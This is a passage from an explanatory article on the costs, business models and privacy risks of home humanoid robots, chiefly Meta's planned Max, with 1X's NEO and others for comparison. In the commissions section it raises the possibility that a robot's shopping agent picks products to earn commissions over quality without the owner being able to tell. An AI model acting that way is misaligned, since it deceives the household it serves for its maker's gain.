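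Renting a Neo for 40 months costs about as much as buying one ($20,000 / $499). The purchase price includes a three-year warranty, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Buying therefore becomes cheaper than renting only four months after the warranty ends, when paying to repair a broken hand could wipe out the savings.

Other companies have announced these terms:

| Robot | How it moves | Price | Monthly rent | Deliveries |
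|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | Legs | $20,000 | $499 | Planned to start in 2026 |
| Weave Isaac 1 | Wheels | $7,999 | $449 | California from fall 2026 |
| Tuesday Labs Voxel | Legs | About $20,000, not final | None reported | 2028 or later |

The Voxel figures come from a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of the newsletter The Rundown Robotics. The summary also lists Unitree's H2, a full-size humanoid that isn't designed mainly for homes, at $29,900.

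Weave charges almost as much rent as 1X for a robot that costs less than half as much to buy. Its rent adds up to the purchase price in only 18 months. Perhaps Weave would rather sell its robots, but the rent may also be high because much of it pays for things other than the machine. A rough monthly budget for a rented robot, using invented but plausible costs, looks like this:

| Monthly cost | Robot that costs $20,000 to build | Robot that costs $10,000 to build |
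|---|---|---|
| The machine, spread over five years | $333 | $167 |
| Repairs, at 10% of its cost per year | $167 | $83 |
| Computing, at the price of Muse's cheaper plan | $20 | $20 |
| A remote operator for one hour a week, at $20 an hour | $87 | $87 |
| Total | $607 | $357 |

At $499 a month, the company would lose $108 on the first robot and make $142 on the second, before paying for delivery, insurance or research. The operator is the biggest risk to the budget, because an hour of help every day instead of every week would alone cost about $600 a month. Meta would therefore have to make the robot much more reliable at chores before a flat monthly fee could be profitable.

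Customers can also return a rented robot. NEO's rental has a six-month minimum (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*), which guarantees 1X only $2,994, or 15% of the purchase price. If the customer then returned the robot, 1X would have to clean and repair it and find another renter. That may be one reason 1X gives priority to customers who pay in full and ships rented robots later.

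The fee can't rise much either, because people can hire a cleaner instead. Fortune (2025) put the average price of a housekeeper at $170 to $220 per visit, so NEO's rent would pay for two or three visits a month. A human cleaner can scrub a bath, which no company has shown a humanoid doing reliably. But the robot is there every day, and a household with small children may care more about having toys picked up every evening than about a scrubbed bath.

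### Could Meta profit from selling robots?

Meta's record with hardware isn't encouraging. Reality Labs lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). The division spent more than $10 for every dollar it received. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put the division's total losses at nearly $88 billion by mid-2026.

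Much of this money went into research on future products, so the losses don't mean Meta loses money on each headset. Sales of its AI glasses are also growing. But glasses are small and fairly cheap, and Meta makes them with EssilorLuxottica, an established eyewear company. Even Meta's most ambitious new device, a pair of virtual reality glasses due in spring 2027, costs $1,300, far less than 1X charges for NEO.

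Robot sales can't cover Reality Labs' losses soon. Meta expects the division to lose about $15 billion in 2027. If Meta earned $5,000 on each robot, it would have to sell 3 million a year to offset that loss, about 200 times as many humanoids as the whole industry shipped in 2025.

Meta could still choose to sell robots at a loss to build up a market. Its apps made an operating profit of $17.1 billion in the third quarter (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*). Selling 100,000 robots at $10,000 below cost would lose Meta $1 billion, which it could afford. But it has less cash to spare than it used to. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that free cash flow for the quarter was minus $2.1 billion because of spending on AI, and that Meta is moving investment away from Reality Labs to fund that work. That shift could hurt the robot's hardware while helping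 its software, since the two belong to different parts of the company.

### Licensing the software

Bosworth plans to license robot software, which would spare Meta the cost of factories and repairs. According to MacRumors' *Like Apple, Meta is working on humanoid robots*, the plan includes sensors, so Meta might sell some components too.

Revenue from the fees would be small at first. If Meta charged $500 per robot and every humanoid shipped in 2025 had used its software, it would have received about $7.5 million. If a million robots shipped each year, it would receive $500 million a year, only slightly more than Reality Labs' revenue in one quarter.

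Google lets phone makers use the basic Android system for free, and earns money from search advertising and app sales on the phones. If Meta copied this approach, it would license Muse to get it into other companies' robots, but would still have to earn its money from subscriptions, advertising or shopping.

Meta tried something similar with headsets. In 2024 it announced that Asus and Lenovo would build devices using its Horizon operating system, but it paused the program in late 2025 to concentrate on its own hardware. A robot maker considering Meta's software could reasonably ask whether Meta might do the same with robots.

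### Advertising and shopping commissions

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in third-quarter revenue, or 98%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That is about $6 a month for each of Meta's 3.64 billion daily users. American users bring in several times the average, but even $50 a month would cover only a tenth of NEO's rent. Advertising is therefore very unlikely to pay for a home robot.

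Commissions look a little better because Muse can already buy things for people. A robot that detects that the dishwasher tablets are running out could order more. If a household spent $300 a month this way and shops paid Meta 5%, Meta would receive $15, a bit less than it gets from a $20 subscription. But Meta would earn more when the robot bought more, and the owner couldn't easily tell whether it chose a detergent for its quality or for the commission.

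Meta has promised not to use people's conversations with Muse for advertising, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). That promise may not cover what a robot sees. For example, a robot tidying the bathroom could find a pregnancy test even if the person who took it had never mentioned a pregnancy to Muse.

Of the four models, Meta seems most likely to combine a high purchase price with a monthly fee, because the others bring in too little per robot. It could add advertising and commissions later, once enough homes have robots to make them worthwhile.

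### What the robot would record

Privacy is less of an issue with factory robots because they mostly move boxes and pallets, a guest explained on the American radio program Science Friday. A home robot needs cameras to avoid the dog and microphones to hear requests, and it has to take both into bedrooms and bathrooms to tidy them.

Some of the most useful features also need a long memory. Tuesday Labs says Voxel will tell its owners where it last saw their keys. The robot can't know in advance what people will lose, so it has to remember where it saw many things, including medicines, letters and bottles of wine. Over several months, these records would reveal a lot about someone's health, finances and habits. Glasses record only what the wearer is looking at, and people can leave a phone in another room, but a robot moves around by itself and may work while nobody is watching it.

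The recordings would be valuable to Meta even if it never used them for advertising. Figure AI's dataset of human behavior grows by about 50,000 hours a day. About 6,300 home robots, each recording for eight hours a day, would collect as much, and they would also record their own mistakes. Meta would have less reason to show advertisements if it charged a subscription, but it would still have as much reason to keep the video.

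### Meta's privacy record

Critics of Max mostly worried about China. Hintze named data leaks and remote access as possible dangers of the partnership, and the US government fears both from foreign robots. A PCWPlus headline called it "not a reassuring thought" that Zuckerberg was making humanoids with the Chinese, but the article doesn't explain why.

The objection to Meta itself goes back at least to 2025, when news of its robot plans first came out and SlashGear's *After Facebook, Would You Trust A Meta-Powered Humanoid Robot In Your Home?* cited two of the largest privacy penalties ever. The US Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019 for misleading users about their control over personal information. Ireland's regulator fined it about $1.3 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The Irish case is about where data goes rather than how Meta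 uses it, but it would matter for a robot in Germany that sends video to an American data center.

A much larger penalty followed in October 2026, ten days before the news about Max. According to Gerut, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and Meta plans to appeal. In the scandal, a political consulting firm obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app, which collected most of their data because a friend had taken the quiz, not because they had. A home robot raises the same problem, because the owner may have agreed to the recording but guests, babysitters and children usually haven't.

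Meta's camera glasses are the closest thing it sells to a robot's eyes, and they have had problems too:

- **Identifying strangers.** In 2024 two Harvard students connected the glasses to face recognition software and used them to find the names and addresses of people they met. The software wasn't Meta's, but its camera made this easy to do unnoticed.
- **The recording light.** A small light shows when the glasses are filming. In 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling it for $60.
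- **Voice recordings.** In April 2025 Meta removed the setting that let owners stop it from storing their voice commands. Owners can still delete the recordings afterwards.

The last change is probably the most relevant to a robot because it concerns Meta's own policy rather than what other people did with the product. It suggests that the privacy settings available when a device goes on sale may not last.

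Meta doesn't seem to have described any privacy safeguards for Max, which is unsurprising for a research machine. The closest guide is Muse, which gives each user a separate virtual machine, according to Constantin. A virtual machine is a software copy of a computer, isolated from the others on the same hardware. This should stop one person's agent from reading another person's files, but it doesn't by itself stop Meta from reading both people's files.

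### Problems any maker would have

Many of these concerns are not specific to Meta. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had taken intimate pictures, including one of a woman on a toilet, and that workers labeling the images to train AI had shared them on social media. iRobot said the people in the test had agreed to send it data, but they surely hadn't expected the pictures to be shared this way. The workers were labeling the pictures for Scale AI, in which Meta later bought its 49% stake.

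Remote operators create a similar risk because they look through the robot's cameras while they work. Early buyers of 1X's NEO have to allow both remote guidance and the collection of training data in their homes, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a $20,000 Home Humanoid*. Owners can schedule the sessions, approve each one before an operator takes over, and mark rooms that the robot may not enter. The robot can blur people's faces, and IBTimes UK's *How Much is NEO Robot?* adds that lights on its ears show when someone is operating it. Meta could copy these sensible protections, but an operator can still recognize a neighbor's living room when faces are blurred.

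Hackers, recordings of guests and police requests for video are also problems for every manufacturer. Meta raises particular concerns because it depends on advertising, has a history with regulators, and already knows so much about people from Facebook and Instagram. A startup that films someone's kitchen may know little else about them, whereas Meta could link the video to years of messages, photographs and friendships.

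Meta could reduce the risk by having Max's onboard Jetson Thor computer process the images, send Muse only a short description such as "five plates on the table", and delete the video. Outside researchers could partly check this by measuring how much data the robot uploads. But Meta would then lose most of the recordings it needs to make the robot better at chores.
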